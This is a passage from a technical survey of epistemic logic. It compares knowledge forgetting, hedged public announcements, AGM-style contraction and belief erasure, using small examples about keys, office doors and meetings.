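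- **Irrelevance:** Γ′ is irrelevant to p.

They prove that Γ′ satisfies all four if and only if it is equivalent to forget(Γ, p). Weakening and irrelevance ensure that Γ′ contains only consequences of Γ that we can state without p, and positive persistence ensures that it implies all of them. Negative persistence is redundant because, as Delgrande notes, it follows from weakening. A weaker knowledge base cannot have additional consequences. He also shows that the same postulates characterise his own definition in every logic it covers.

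Zhang and Zhou use knowledge forgetting to study a card game for a player with limited memory. Five cards, numbered 1 to 5, lie face down. The player can hold two cards at a time and may pick up three in all. She wins if she ends with two cards that add up to 6 or 7. When she discards a card, she forgets its number. If she still holds one card, the only number she can rule out for the cards on the table is the one in her hand so, unlike a player with perfect recall, she considers it possible that one of them has the number she discarded.

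### Forgetting as an update that produces ignorance

Forgetting p from a knowledge base that contains Kp and Kq leaves Kq. The result does not imply that the agent has become ignorant of p, because Kq is true of agents who know p, agents who know ¬p and agents who know neither.

In an earlier proposal, *Knowledge updates*, Baral and Zhang (2004) treat forgetting φ as an update after which the agent must know neither φ nor ¬φ (¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ). Among the models that meet this condition, they select those closest to the original, comparing the actual worlds first and the agent's factual knowledge second. Since the agent can become ignorant without any change in the facts, the actual world stays the same. If she knew φ, she now considers exactly one additional world possible, in which φ is false. If she knew ¬φ, φ is true in the additional world, and if she knew neither, nothing changes.

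For the agent who knows p and q, there are two possible results:

```
Before       u: p, q

After        u: p, q      ¬p, q
   or        u: p, q      ¬p, ¬q
```

In the first model she still knows q, and in the second she still knows p ↔ q. Neither model preserves everything that the other does, so Baral and Zhang count both as minimal. Contraction would use a ranking to choose between them, but here there is nothing to decide the choice. The updated knowledge base therefore entails only what is true in both models, so Kq does not follow. The added world can even differ on several other atoms at once, so in forgetting the office key she might also lose the knowledge that her office is on the second floor.

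Zhang and Zhou object that forgetting one fact should not affect knowledge of an unrelated one. The update violates positive persistence, since Kq no longer follows from the knowledge base. It also violates weakening, because the new knowledge base implies that the agent is ignorant of p, which did not follow before. It violates irrelevance because we cannot state this ignorance without mentioning p.

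Adding only one world can also preserve too much knowledge. Suppose the agent knows p but doesn't know whether q is true, so she considers (p, q) and (p, ¬q) possible. If the added world is (¬p, q), she still knows p ∨ q. That is, she knows that if the large key doesn't fit the office, the small key fits the cabinet, although her only reason for believing this was that she knew p.

The approach has two advantages over atom forgetting: it works for any factual statement, including compound ones, and it does not affect an agent who did not know whether the statement was true.

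### Several agents

With several agents, a knowledge base may contain statements such as "Anne knows that Bill doesn't know p". The definition by bisimilarity still applies if we require matching arrows for every agent. It is less obvious that a formula can always express the result. *Forgetting in Multi-Agent Modal Logics* (Fang, Liu and van Ditmarsch, 2016) showed that such a formula always exists in the multi-agent versions of K, D, T, K45, KD45 and S5. (D requires only that beliefs be consistent, and K45 only that they be introspective.) In K4 and S4, where agents know what they know but may not know what they don't know, there is sometimes no such formula, even for a single agent.

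Their method uses complete descriptions of a model up to a given depth. A description of depth 0 states which atoms are true at the actual world. A description of depth 1 adds, for each agent, exactly which depth-0 descriptions fit the worlds she considers possible. A description of depth 2 does the same with depth-1 descriptions, and so on. Every formula is equivalent to a disjunction of such descriptions. To forget p, we discard the contradictory descriptions and erase every p and ¬p from the rest.

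For example, two descriptions fit an agent who is ignorant of p:

- p is true, and she considers both p-worlds and ¬p-worlds possible.
- p is false, and she considers both p-worlds and ¬p-worlds possible.

After we erase p, both mean only that she considers some world possible, that is, that her beliefs are consistent. Applying Boole's formula to the same ignorance gave a contradiction.

We must discard contradictory disjuncts before erasing p. In a logic where only truths can be known, "p is false, and she considers only p-worlds possible" cannot hold. But erasing p from it would leave a trivial truth, and a disjunction that includes a trivial truth contains no information.

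The method proves that a result exists, but Fang and colleagues call it impractical. With one agent and one atom, there are 2 descriptions of depth 0, 8 of depth 1 and 512 of depth 2. At depth 3 there are 2⁵¹³, a number with 155 digits.

They presented the multi-agent cases of T, K45, KD45 and S5 as open problems. However, both Wang and Fang and Su (2026), in *Uniform Agent-interpolation of Distributed Knowledge*, credit Wolter with a 1998 proof that extends uniform interpolation from one agent to several. Logicians already knew that T and S5 have the property for one agent, so for these two logics, the new contribution in 2016 was the explicit construction, not the existence of a result.

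More recent work adds distributed knowledge, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Wang and Fang prove that a result of forgetting an atom still always exists in all six logics. Erasing p from the descriptions still works for K, D and T. For K45, KD45 and S5 it can give the wrong answer, so they use more detailed descriptions. To forget p from a description of depth k + 1, they erase p from every description of depth 2k + 1 that implies the original.

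Su obtains results for K, D and T differently, using an algorithm that works directly on the rules of proof. The algorithm can also forget agents. For instance, if agents can only know what is true, forgetting Bill from "Bill knows that the large key fits" leaves "the large key fits".

According to Wang and Fang, Studer showed in 2009 that uniform interpolation fails when common knowledge is added to K or K4 with several agents. But Fang and colleagues state that their results extend to common knowledge of factual statements.

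### Comparison with the action models

Atom forgetting and the three-copy action model agree on every formula that does not contain p. By the persistence postulates, such a formula follows from forget(Γ, p) if and only if it followed from Γ. The three-copy update does not affect these formulas either, because the new model is bisimilar to the old one except for p. Updating a model of Γ therefore always produces a model of forget(Γ, p).

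But forget(Γ, p) has other models too, including all the original models of Γ, in which the agent may still know p. The two methods therefore differ on formulas that contain p. Suppose Γ contains Kp and Kq:

| Statement | After forgetting p from Γ | After the three-copy update |
|---|---|---|
| Kq | follows | true |
| ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p | left open | true |
| p | left open | true |

The second row shows the main difference. The action model makes the agent ignorant of p, while atom forgetting removes the information about whether she knows it. Adding ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p to forget(Γ, p) does not always give the same result as the action model. If Γ contains only K(p ↔ q), forgetting p leaves nothing, so the added formula still allows the agent to know p ↔ q. After the three-copy update, an agent with consistent beliefs never knows p ↔ q.

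Zhang and Zhou object that the forgetting of van Ditmarsch and colleagues does not match Boole's when restricted to factual statements. The third row shows why. An action of forgetting changes no facts, so p remains true, whereas Boole's operation removes p from the knowledge base.

The two do match in what the agent knows. Suppose she considers possible exactly the worlds where a factual statement φ is true. After the update, each combination of the other atoms occurs once with p true and once with p false. By the third definition at the start of this section, her factual knowledge then amounts to φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥).

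Whether the difference matters therefore depends on how we read the knowledge base Γ. If Γ is a complete list of the facts an agent knows, and neither p nor ¬p follows from it after forgetting, then she does not know whether p is true. If Γ is a partial description of her knowledge, with sentences such as Kp, she may still know p even when Kp is absent.

Atom forgetting also does not distinguish between the two action models in which Bill notices Anne's forgetting. In one, Anne started to think that Bill might know which key fits, and in the other she still knew that he didn't. Both updated models are bisimilar to the original except for p, so both satisfy the knowledge base that remains after forgetting p.

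## Can beliefs be contracted without a ranking of worlds?

If Alice believes she closed her office door and Bob tells her it might be open, she should stop believing it is closed but not start believing it is open. Belardinelli and Zhang call a remark like Bob's a hedged public announcement. They use an ordinary Kripke model, without a plausibility ordering, to restore the possibility Alice had excluded.

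Let p mean that the door is closed. At world u it is closed and at v it is open. Before Bob speaks, Alice's arrows lead only to u, and afterwards they lead to both worlds:

```
Before     u: p ⟲  <-------  v: ¬p

After      u: p ⟲  <------>  v: ¬p ⟲
```

The lower drawing is the same as the one for the agent who had forgotten which key fits her office.

### Two complaints about plausibility models

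In a plausibility model, Alice believes whatever is true at the worlds she ranks as most plausible. Her ranking is the same at all these worlds, so whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Belardinelli and Zhang object that people can be wrong about their own beliefs. They describe an employer who says she believes in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. She may believe that candidates of that gender are better qualified while wrongly believing that she has no such belief.

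A Kripke model without conditions on its arrows can represent the employer. Suppose the only arrow from the actual world leads to a world x where candidates of one gender are better qualified, and the only arrow from x leads to a world where they are not. The employer then believes that these candidates are better qualified. But she does not believe it at x, the only world she considers possible, so she also believes that she does not believe it.

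This complaint applies to plausibility models but not to every way of ranking worlds. Bonanno's selection function can pick out different closest states depending on which state is actual, and his belief relation only has to be serial. His agents can therefore be wrong about their own beliefs, and their contractions still satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

*Plausibility event models* rank events as well as worlds. The usual rule for combining the two rankings, the Action-Priority Update from *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, gives incoming information priority over prior beliefs. If event e is more plausible than event f, then (w, e) is more plausible than (v, f). The old ranking of w and v matters only if e and f are equally plausible.

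Suppose Alice ranks u above v, and Bob's remark is represented by two events, one that can happen only if the door is closed and one that can happen only if it is open. There are three ways to rank them:

- If the "open" event is more plausible, v comes out on top, and Alice believes that the door is open.
- If the "closed" event is more plausible, u stays on top, and she still believes that the door is closed.
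- If the events tie, the old ranking decides, and u again stays on top.

Alice never suspends judgment. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no other plausibility event model does better. Under the Action-Priority rule, two new worlds tie only if both their events and their old worlds tied. Since u and v did not tie, no copy of u can tie with a copy of v. The most plausible worlds after the update all tie with one another, so they are all copies of u or all copies of v, and Alice has a firm belief about the door either way. (The published proof reaches a contradiction by another route: if the update worked, every copy of v would have a still more plausible copy of v above it, without end.)

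Enriching the language, for example with operators for conditional or safe belief, would not help. If a formula about belief already distinguishes the updated model from the one we want, it will still distinguish them in the richer language.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns one update rule. It does not show that plausibility models cannot represent Alice's suspended judgment, since a ranking in which u and v tie represents it perfectly well. Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2026), in *Suspending Judgement*, produce this ranking by changing the old one directly, without an event model. They call it a "widespread misconception" that dynamic epistemic logic cannot easily accommodate contraction, and they give complete axioms for three operations:

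- *Conservative contraction* by φ raises the most plausible ¬φ-worlds to the top, where they tie with the worlds already there, and leaves the rest of the ranking alone.
- *Moderate contraction* does the same and then ranks all remaining ¬φ-worlds above the remaining φ-worlds.
- *Severe withdrawal* raises every world that is at least as plausible as the best ¬φ-worlds, so that all of these tie at the top.

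In Alice's two-world model, all three make u and v tie.

These operations are less flexible than event models. Any group of agents can contract together while the others keep their rankings, but everyone knows which agents are contracting. Bob therefore cannot whisper his doubt to Alice without the others knowing that she has accepted it. Baltag and colleagues say the hardest problem they leave open is to give a unified account of contraction and revision for several agents, perhaps by extending the Action-Priority Update. The theorem shows that such an extension cannot keep the rule unchanged.

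We could keep the rule if events could change facts, because the theorem covers only events that have preconditions and leave the facts unchanged. If we rank skip and flip, the two events of the two-copy action model for forgetting, as equally plausible, the two copies of u tie as most plausible and Alice suspends judgment. But she would still believe that the door was closed before Bob spoke, and would only suspect that someone had opened it since. Bob's remark should instead make her doubt that she ever closed it.

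### Adding every world where the belief is false

The operation that Belardinelli and Zhang propose keeps the worlds and their facts and changes only the arrows. To contract by φ, apply the following rule to each agent at each world w:

- If she believes φ at w, add arrows from w to every world in the model where φ is false.
- If she does not believe φ at w, leave her arrows from w as they are.

The formula [÷φ]ψ means that ψ is true after the hedged announcement that φ might be false. In the drawing, Alice believes p at both worlds, so contraction by p adds an arrow from each to v.

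The condition that she believes φ keeps agents who already doubted φ from losing other beliefs. Suppose Clark is unsure about the door but believes there is a department meeting in the afternoon. If everyone gained arrows to all the worlds where the door is open, Clark would start to consider worlds without a meeting, and would lose that belief because of a remark that told him nothing new.

The reduction axioms for atoms, negation and "and" have the usual form, and the one for ∀, "at every world of the model", simply moves the action inwards. The axiom for belief is:

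[÷φ]Bψ ↔ B[÷φ]ψ ∧ (Bφ → ∀(¬φ → [÷φ]ψ))

The first part on the right covers the old arrows and requires ψ to be true after the announcement at each world the agent already considers possible. The second part covers the new arrows, which exist only if she believed φ, and requires ψ to be true after the announcement at every world where φ was false. These axioms, together with the rules for belief and ∀ and a rule for replacing equivalent formulas, give a complete proof system.

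A hedged announcement doesn't change the truth value of a factual statement ψ, so for an agent who believes φ the axiom becomes much simpler. The corresponding condition for conservative contraction in a plausibility model, which is also Grove's rule, differs in only one place:

| Operation | She still believes ψ if and only if |
|---|---|
| With a ranking | Bψ ∧ B(ψ \| ¬φ) |
| Without a ranking | Bψ ∧ ∀(¬φ → ψ) |

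With a ranking, ψ has to be true at the most plausible ¬φ-worlds. Without one, it has to be true at all of them.

The axiom also tells us when Alice gives up p itself. Putting p for both φ and ψ gives Bp ∧ (Bp → ∀(¬p → p)), which reduces to ∀p:

[÷p]Bp ↔ ∀p

She still believes that the door is closed after Bob's remark only if it is closed at every world of the model.

### Which postulates hold

AGM deals only with beliefs about facts. Van Benthem and Smets point out that this side-steps a problem, because a statement about the agent's beliefs may change its truth value when her beliefs change. Once the language includes such statements, most of the AGM postulates need a restriction:

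| Postulate | When it holds for contraction by φ |
|---|---|
| Closure | always |
| Extensionality | always |
| Consistency (consistent beliefs stay consistent) | always |
| Success | if φ is factual and false at some world |
| Inclusion | for factual beliefs |
| Conjunctive overlap | for factual beliefs |
| Conjunctive inclusion | for factual beliefs, if the conjunct she loses is also factual |
| Vacuity | if no agent believes φ at any world |
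| Recovery | not in general |

Consistency holds because contraction never removes an arrow, so an agent who considered some world possible still does.

Inclusion requires that Alice gain no beliefs. This holds for factual beliefs, because adding worlds cannot make more facts true in all of them. But after Bob's remark, Alice believes that she has no opinion about the door, which she did not believe before. Any introspective agent who suspends judgment will gain such a belief, so the exception is harmless.

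The two postulates about conjunctions hold because p ∧ q is false at exactly the worlds where p or q is false. If a factual belief survives the loss of p and the loss of q, it is true at all of these worlds, so it survives the loss of p ∧ q. And if Alice believes both p and q, giving up p ∧ q adds every world that giving up p adds.

Vacuity requires a stronger condition because the announcement is public. Suppose Clark has no opinion about whether the door is closed but believes that Alice thinks it is. Bob's remark doesn't change Clark's arrows, but it changes Alice's arrows at the worlds Clark considers possible. Clark therefore stops believing that Alice thinks the door is closed, while his beliefs about the facts stay the same.

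The failure of recovery has a similar cause. If the door is closed and the caretaker announces this after Bob's remark, his announcement deletes exactly the worlds that Alice had added, and she regains her old beliefs about the facts. But the announcement also convinces Clark, so if Alice used to believe that Clark was unsure about the door, she does not regain that belief.

### An announcement that refutes itself

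Suppose Bob chooses different words and tells Alice that she might have a *false belief* that her door is closed. He is suggesting that ¬p ∧ Bp might be true, so the model has to be contracted by the negation of that formula.

| | At u | At v |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p ∧ Bp before the remark | false | true |
| ¬p ∧ Bp after the remark | false | false |

As described earlier, Alice gains arrows to v, so she no longer believes at either world that the door is closed. But she still believes that she has no false belief about whether it is closed.

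Success fails here, but the result is reasonable. Bob wanted Alice to doubt that the door was closed, and now she does. Since she has no opinion about the door, she also correctly believes that she has no false belief about it.

Belardinelli and Zhang call a statement self-refuting if, whenever it is true, the hedged announcement that it might be true makes it false. The Moore sentence "the door is open and Alice doesn't believe it", ¬p ∧ ¬B¬p, becomes false after an ordinary announcement but stays true after a hedged one. An ordinary announcement removes arrows, which can create beliefs. A hedged one adds arrows, which can destroy beliefs about facts but not create them, so Alice still doesn't believe that the door is open.

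More generally, if a statement contains only atoms, negated atoms, "and", "or" and the operator ¬B¬ ("she considers it possible that"), it stays true after the suggestion that it might be true. Some other statements, such as p ∧ Bp, also stay true. Belardinelli and Zhang leave open exactly which statements do.

If a single agent has S5 knowledge, any true statement φ about facts and her knowledge stays true after the suggestion that φ might be true. She considers the actual world possible, so she doesn't know ¬φ, and the suggestion changes none of her arrows. A hedged announcement can therefore make such an agent lose knowledge only if what it suggests is false.

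### Full meet contraction

Suppose the model contains a world for every combination of truth values. Then ∀(¬φ → ψ) means that ψ follows logically from ¬φ, and an agent who gives up φ keeps a factual belief only if it does. AGM theorists call this full meet contraction, because it keeps only what all the largest subsets of her beliefs that do not imply φ have in common. A lemma of Katsuno and Mendelzon, restated in *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014), describes the result in terms of worlds:

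worlds after full meet contraction by φ = old belief worlds ∪ all ¬φ-worlds

Full meet contraction satisfies all eight AGM postulates. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) defines it by a ranking in which all worlds outside the agent's beliefs are equally plausible. Grove's picture of this ranking has one disc for the agent's beliefs and one larger disc for everything else. If a model contains every combination of truth values, contracting without a ranking therefore changes factual beliefs in the same way as contracting with this one.

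With such a ranking, Alice loses far too many beliefs, just as the agent who came to doubt something about a key lost her belief about which floor her office is on when every ¬p-world was added. Alice no longer believes that there will be a meeting in the afternoon, only that there will be one if her door is closed. If there are ten atoms and she has a definite opinion on each, she starts with one world and ends with 513, because contraction adds the 512 of the 1,024 possible worlds where p is false. If Bob then reports that the door was open, she is left with the 512 worlds where it was open. She believes that the door was open and what follows from that, but nothing else about the facts.

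For this reason, few people defend full meet contraction as an account of how people should change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it has "highly unrealistic properties". Straccia and Casini object that it removes too much, as do Baltag and colleagues.

Full meet contraction is more useful as a component of other operations. *In praise of full meet contraction* (2006) explains that every plausible contraction by a sentence can be reconstructed as full meet contraction by a suitably chosen sentence. The choice of sentence then determines which worlds are added, as a ranking otherwise would. For example, if Alice wants to give up p but keep her belief q that there will be a meeting, she can contract by q → p, which she believes because she believes p. This sentence is false only at worlds where there is a meeting and the door is open, so she adds just those worlds,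 losing p and keeping q. If she contracted by ¬q → p instead, she would add the worlds where the door is open and there is no meeting, and would lose q as well.

### Choosing which possibilities to add

Contracting by one sentence is not always enough when there are several agents. Suppose Alice believes that her door is closed and that there will be a meeting. Clark is unsure about both, but he believes that Alice has the right opinion about each. Bob then tells them both that the door might be open. Alice should keep her opinion about the meeting, and Clark should still believe that she has one.

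For all Clark knows, Alice may believe there will be a meeting or believe there won't. She should add a world with an open door and a meeting if she believes there will be one, and a world with an open door and no meeting if she believes there won't. A single sentence φ would have to be false at both worlds, so Alice's arrows would lead to both in either case, and she would lose her opinion about the meeting. Belardinelli and Zhang conclude that contraction by φ gives the wrong result for every φ in their language.

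They therefore introduce more general event models, in which each agent has a second relation between events. An ordinary arrow from e to f means that e does not rule out f. What they write as a plus arrow means that e introduces f as a new possibility. The update rule becomes:

An arrow leads from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if a plus arrow leads from e to f, or ordinary arrows lead both from w to v and from e to f.

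A plus arrow has this effect even if the agent had ruled out v, just as events alone determined the arrows of van Benthem and Liu's forgetful updaters. Unlike a forgetful updater, the agent can keep the rest of her memory because of the ordinary arrows.

For the door and the meeting, there are four events, one for each combination of truth values. Ordinary arrows join all of them for both agents, and only Alice has plus arrows:

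| Event, with its precondition | Alice's plus arrow leads to |
|---|---|
| door closed, meeting | door open, meeting |
| door closed, no meeting | door open, no meeting |
| door open, meeting | none |
| door open, no meeting | none |

At the actual world, Alice now considers it possible that the door is open, but she still believes that there will be a meeting. Clark no longer believes that she has an opinion about the door, but he still believes that she has one about the meeting.

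These event models can also represent a private remark. Suppose Alice has told Clark that she locked the door, and Bob expresses his doubt to her while Clark is distracted. Clark's arrows lead to an event in which Bob says nothing, so Clark still believes that the door is closed and that Alice believes it too.

The reduction axiom for belief combines ∀ for plus arrows with B for ordinary ones:

[U,e]Bφ ↔ (pre(e) → the conjunction of ∀[U,f]φ for all f that a plus arrow reaches from e, and of B[U,f]φ for all f that an ordinary arrow reaches from e)

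Belardinelli and Zhang use it to obtain a complete logic that includes both ordinary action models and hedged announcements. They represent contraction by φ with one event for each combination of φ's truth value and the set of agents who believe it, so two agents require eight events. A general update first removes possibilities and then adds others, so it always produces a simulation of a refinement.

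The general models avoid the excessive loss, but neither Bob's words nor Alice's beliefs determine the plus arrows. If we had drawn the arrow from "door closed, meeting" to "door open, no meeting" instead, Alice would have lost her belief in the meeting. Belardinelli and Zhang also suggest adding only worlds compatible with her background knowledge or "entrenched" beliefs, but entrenchment is Gärdenfors's term for his ranking of sentences. A plus arrow doesn't rank anything, but whoever draws it has to decide what Alice will keep, which was the purpose of the ranking.

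### Knowledge and missing worlds

The operation can also be applied to knowledge, with K in place of B. Let p mean once more that the large key fits the office door. In the first drawing of the office key, u and v each have an arrow only to themselves, and contraction by p gives:

```
Before     u: p ⟲             v: ¬p ⟲

After      u: p ⟲  ------->   v: ¬p ⟲
```

The agent knew p at u, so she gains an arrow from u to v. She did not know p at v, so she gains no arrow there, and none leads from v back to u. At u she now knows neither p nor ¬p. But she also considers v possible, and at v she knows ¬p, so at u she does not know that she doesn't know ¬p. The model began in S5 and has lost negative introspection. Belardinelli and Zhang regard such losses as undesirable and leave open which general event models avoid them. The forgetting actions, by contrast, always preserve S5.

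The agent loses p only because the model contains v. Erasing v makes ∀p true without changing the truth value at u of any formula about facts and knowledge. By the equivalence [÷p]Bp ↔ ∀p, again with K for B, contraction then has no effect, and she still knows that the large key fits. Anything true throughout the model is immune to contraction, even an ordinary fact about a key, whereas in AGM only logical truths are immune.

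Including every combination of truth values would guarantee that v is available, but contraction would then be full meet. Between these extremes, the choice of worlds determines what she keeps. Let q again mean that the small key fits the cabinet, and suppose she knows both p and q. If the only other world makes p false and q true, she loses p and keeps q. If the only other world makes both false, she loses q too but keeps p ↔ q. Although the model has no ranking, leaving a world out has the same effect as ranking it so low that contraction never reaches it.

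General event models have the same limitation. They can rearrange the arrows of a finite model in any way if each of its worlds satisfies a formula that no other world does, but they have no postconditions, so every new world has the same facts as an old one. If the large key fits at every old world, it fits at every new one. The forgetting actions create the missing ¬p-world by making p false in a copy of each world the agent considers possible, so they work even when the model consists of u alone.

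## When do forgetting and contraction give different results?

Two small cases show how forgetting and contraction differ. In the first, the agent knows that the large key fits the office door (p) and that the small key fits the cabinet (q). In the second, she knows only that the two locks take different keys (p ↔ q), so she considers (p, q) and (¬p, ¬q) possible and has no opinion about p. The table gives the strongest factual statement she still knows after each operation. For the two contractions, the model contains all four combinations of truth values for p and q.

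| Operation | Case one: she knew p and q | Case two: she knew only p ↔ q |
|---|---|---|
| Atom forgetting | q | nothing |
| Forgetting whether, [‡p] | q | nothing |
| Contraction by p with a ranking | q, p ↔ q or only p → q, depending on the ranking | p ↔ q |
| Contraction by p without a ranking | p → q | p ↔ q |

In case one, every operation removes p, and they differ only in what else they remove. Forgetting adds the world (¬p, q). Ranking-based contraction adds (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q) or both, depending on the ranking, and Belardinelli and Zhang's 2026 operation always adds both.

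In case two, only forgetting changes her beliefs. Forgetting p makes her consider all four combinations possible, so she no longer believes the locks are linked. Both contractions change her beliefs only if she believes p, which she doesn't.

### Vacuity and recovery

Forgetting violates vacuity in case two, because the agent's beliefs change even though she did not believe p. Recovery also fails in this case, because learning p afterwards does not restore p ↔ q. In case one, where she knew p, relearning it restores everything she knew.

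We can say exactly when recovery holds for an atom p. If the agent considers possible exactly the worlds where φ is true, then after forgetting p she knows φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥) and its consequences. Given p, φ is equivalent to φ(⊤), so when she relearns p she regains φ if and only if φ(⊥) implies φ(⊤). If she knew p before forgetting it, φ(⊥) is a contradiction and therefore implies φ(⊤), so recovery is guaranteed. If she did not know p, recovery may still hold, but only if learning p supplies what she lost. For example, an agent who knew only p ∨ q loses it when she forgets p and regains it when she relearns p, since p implies p ∨ q.

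Delgrande writes that forgetting an atom satisfies the AGM postulates, and credits this result to Nayak, Chen and Lin's *Forgetting and Update*. Case two is a counterexample, since those postulates include vacuity and recovery. Nayak, Chen and Lin instead prove that forgetting an atom is closely related to erasure, a different operation with weaker postulates.

### Changing each world separately

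Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon introduced erasure in 1992. Contraction suits an agent who changes her mind about an unchanged world, and erasure suits one who learns that the world may have changed. *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic*, by Creignou, Ktari and Papini, illustrates the difference with two objects, A and B. An agent believes that exactly one of them is on a table, and someone then orders a robot to make sure that B is not on the table.

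Contraction by "B is on the table" has no effect, because the agent did not believe it. Erasure looks at each of her possible worlds in turn. If A was on the table, the robot had nothing to do. If B was on the table, the robot may have removed it, which would leave the table empty. She therefore adds an empty table to the possibilities she already had. The general rule is:

worlds after erasing φ = old worlds ∪ the ¬φ-worlds nearest to each old world

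Grove's rule for contraction uses one ranking around the whole set of belief worlds and adds only the best ¬φ-worlds in that ranking. Erasure gives each belief world its own ranking, with that world first, and adds the ¬φ-worlds nearest to each one. Creignou and her co-authors proved in 2024 that the operations of this form, with complete rankings, are exactly those that satisfy eight postulates. One of these is a weak form of vacuity, under which erasing φ changes nothing if the agent believes ¬φ. The postulate does not guarantee this if the agent has no opinion about φ.

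There is a reason why erasure cannot promise more. No operation that treats each world separately can satisfy full vacuity if it also succeeds in removing beliefs:

1. To remove p from an agent who considers only (p, q) possible, the operation must add at least one ¬p-world.
2. In case two, (p, q) is one of her two worlds, so the operation adds the same ¬p-worlds again. Vacuity allows no new worlds, so the only one it can have added is (¬p, ¬q).
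3. Another agent knows only q and considers (p, q) and (¬p, q) possible. By the same reasoning, the only world the operation can have added is (¬p, q).

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Contraction avoids the problem because its ranking depends on the whole belief set, so it can treat (p, q) differently depending on which other worlds the agent considers possible. The actions [†p] and [‡p] copy each world separately, so they cannot satisfy vacuity without a prior condition on what the agent knows.

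### Atom forgetting as symmetric erasure

Erasure depends on which worlds are nearest. One measure counts the atoms on which two worlds differ. Marianne Winslett's measure compares the sets of differing atoms, so one world is nearer than another if its set is a proper subset of the other's. The two measures agree when we erase a single atom, because the nearest world is always the one that differs only in that atom.

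In case two, erasing p adds the world (¬p, q), but she still knows p → q. Erasing ¬p adds (p, ¬q), but she still knows q → p. Together, the two results include all four worlds, the same set that forgetting p gives.

This holds in general. Erasing p gives every old p-world a twin in which p is false, and erasing ¬p gives every old ¬p-world a twin in which p is true. Together they give every old world its twin, which is how we defined atom forgetting in terms of worlds. Write φ ⊖ p for the result of erasing p from φ, and φ ⊕ p for the result of updating φ after a change that makes p true, which replaces each old world by its nearest p-world. Nayak and colleagues prove four equivalences:

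- forget(φ, p) ↔ (φ ⊖ p) ∨ (φ ⊖ ¬p)
- forget(φ, p) ↔ (φ ⊕ p) ∨ (φ ⊕ ¬p)
- φ ⊕ p ↔ forget(φ, p) ∧ p
- φ ⊖ p ↔ forget(φ, p) ∧ (p → φ)

They call the right-hand side of the first line symmetric erasure and the right-hand side of the second symmetric update. Katsuno and Mendelzon had used "symmetric erasure" for the second, and reported that Winslett called the same operation forgetting in an unpublished manuscript. The events t and f in the three-copy action model carry out the two updates in the second line, one making p true and the other making it false. The unchanged copy adds no new combinations of atoms.

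Recovery fails in case two because, as the third line shows, forgetting p and then adding p has the same result as an update with p. An update is the right response to a change in the world. Suppose an agent knows that the office door and the cabinet take different keys. If a locksmith then alters the office door so that it takes the large key, she should not conclude anything about the cabinet. But she should draw a conclusion about it if the caretaker tells her that the large key has fitted the office door all along. An agent who forgets p and then hears the caretaker treats his information as news of a change.

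Forgetting that p, [†p], corresponds to plain erasure because both add, for each world, a copy in which p is false. So [†p] violates vacuity in case two, where the agent is left knowing only p → q. But it satisfies recovery for factual knowledge, whether or not the agent knew p, because relearning p removes every added world.

The equivalences depend on how we measure the distance between worlds. Nayak and colleagues prove that they hold if and only if each world is nearest to itself and, among the worlds that give an atom the opposite value, the one that differs in no other atom is strictly nearest. Their counterexample is the "drastic" distance, which makes all other worlds equally far from a given world. Under this distance, erasing p from a p-world adds every ¬p-world, just as full meet contraction does.

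Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2008), in *Compositional Belief Update*, obtain forgetting in another way, from an update operator that works through a statement piece by piece. To update with a disjunction, it updates with each part separately and keeps all the results. Updating with p ∨ ¬p therefore makes p true in one result and false in the other, which they prove is the same as forgetting p. This means a logical truth can change an agent's beliefs, which one of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates forbids. They defend the result with the example of an agent who believes that a coin shows heads. Someone tosses it out of her sight, and all she can say about its new position is "heads or tails", so she should stop believing that it shows heads.

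Forgetting and erasure give different results on p ↔ q, where forgetting p leaves nothing and erasing p leaves p → q. The same paper illustrates the difference with p ∨ q, which forgetting p reduces to nothing. It claims that erasure never affects beliefs that do not imply the erased statement, but that property is contraction's vacuity, which erasure lacks. The paper's own erasure operator also reduces p ∨ q to nothing when we erase p.

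The piecemeal method extends to compound statements. Nayak and colleagues had doubted that these connections could, because forgetting an arbitrary formula seemed to mean removing all its atoms from the language. To erase a conjunction, the method adds the results of erasing each conjunct, and to erase a disjunction of literals, it makes all of them false together. The result can depend on how we word the statement, but Delgrande and colleagues avoid this by first rewriting the update as a disjunction of its prime implicants. Erasing π then adds, for each old world and each prime implicate of π, a copy of the world where that clause is false. If we do the same for ¬π, we get the worlds that strong forgetting, [‡*π], adds. Strong forgetting is therefore symmetric erasure for compound statements, at least for factual knowledge.

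### The price of having no ranking

In case one, when neither operation uses a ranking, forgetting p keeps q, whereas contraction keeps only p → q. The extra information in the result of forgetting must therefore come from something other than a ranking.

In case one, an operation that receives only the set of worlds the agent considers possible and the set of worlds where p is true cannot distinguish (¬p, q) from (¬p, ¬q), because the agent has ruled out both and p is false at both. The operation must therefore add both or neither. Removing p requires adding at least one, so it adds both, and she is left with p → q. Any operation that does better must use other information, such as a ranking, a record of how she learned each fact, or a list of atoms.

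Forgetting uses the list of atoms. We saw earlier that if we describe the keys with p and r, where r means p ↔ q, an agent who forgets p keeps r and loses q. Counting the atoms that change from the actual world (p, q) shows why:

| World | Changes if the atoms are p and q | Changes if the atoms are p and r |
|---|---|---|
| (¬p, q): the small key opens both locks | p | p and r |
| (¬p, ¬q): the keys are the other way round | p and q | p |

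The worlds are the same in both columns, but the nearest one is different. Forgetting p always adds the world that needs one change.

For an agent who knows p, forgetting it is a ranked contraction. Mukesh Dalal proposed ranking worlds by the smallest number of atoms on which they differ from some world the agent considers possible, and the resulting contraction satisfies all the AGM postulates. If she knows p, every ¬p-world is at least one change away from her worlds, and those exactly one change away are copies of her worlds with p made false. Dalal's contraction and forgetting both add these copies. The two can give different results only when she does not know p, because Dalal's contraction then does nothing. Forgetting does not require a separate ranking, but choosing the atoms has the same effect as choosing Dalal's ranking.

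Whether forgetting violates vacuity also depends on which atoms we choose. With p and r as atoms, the agent in case two knows only r. Forgetting p then swaps her two worlds, (p, q) and (¬p, ¬q), and adds no others, so she loses no knowledge. Neither contraction depends on the choice of atoms, because renaming the facts changes neither the ranking of worlds nor the set of worlds where p is false.

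### Laws that connect atoms

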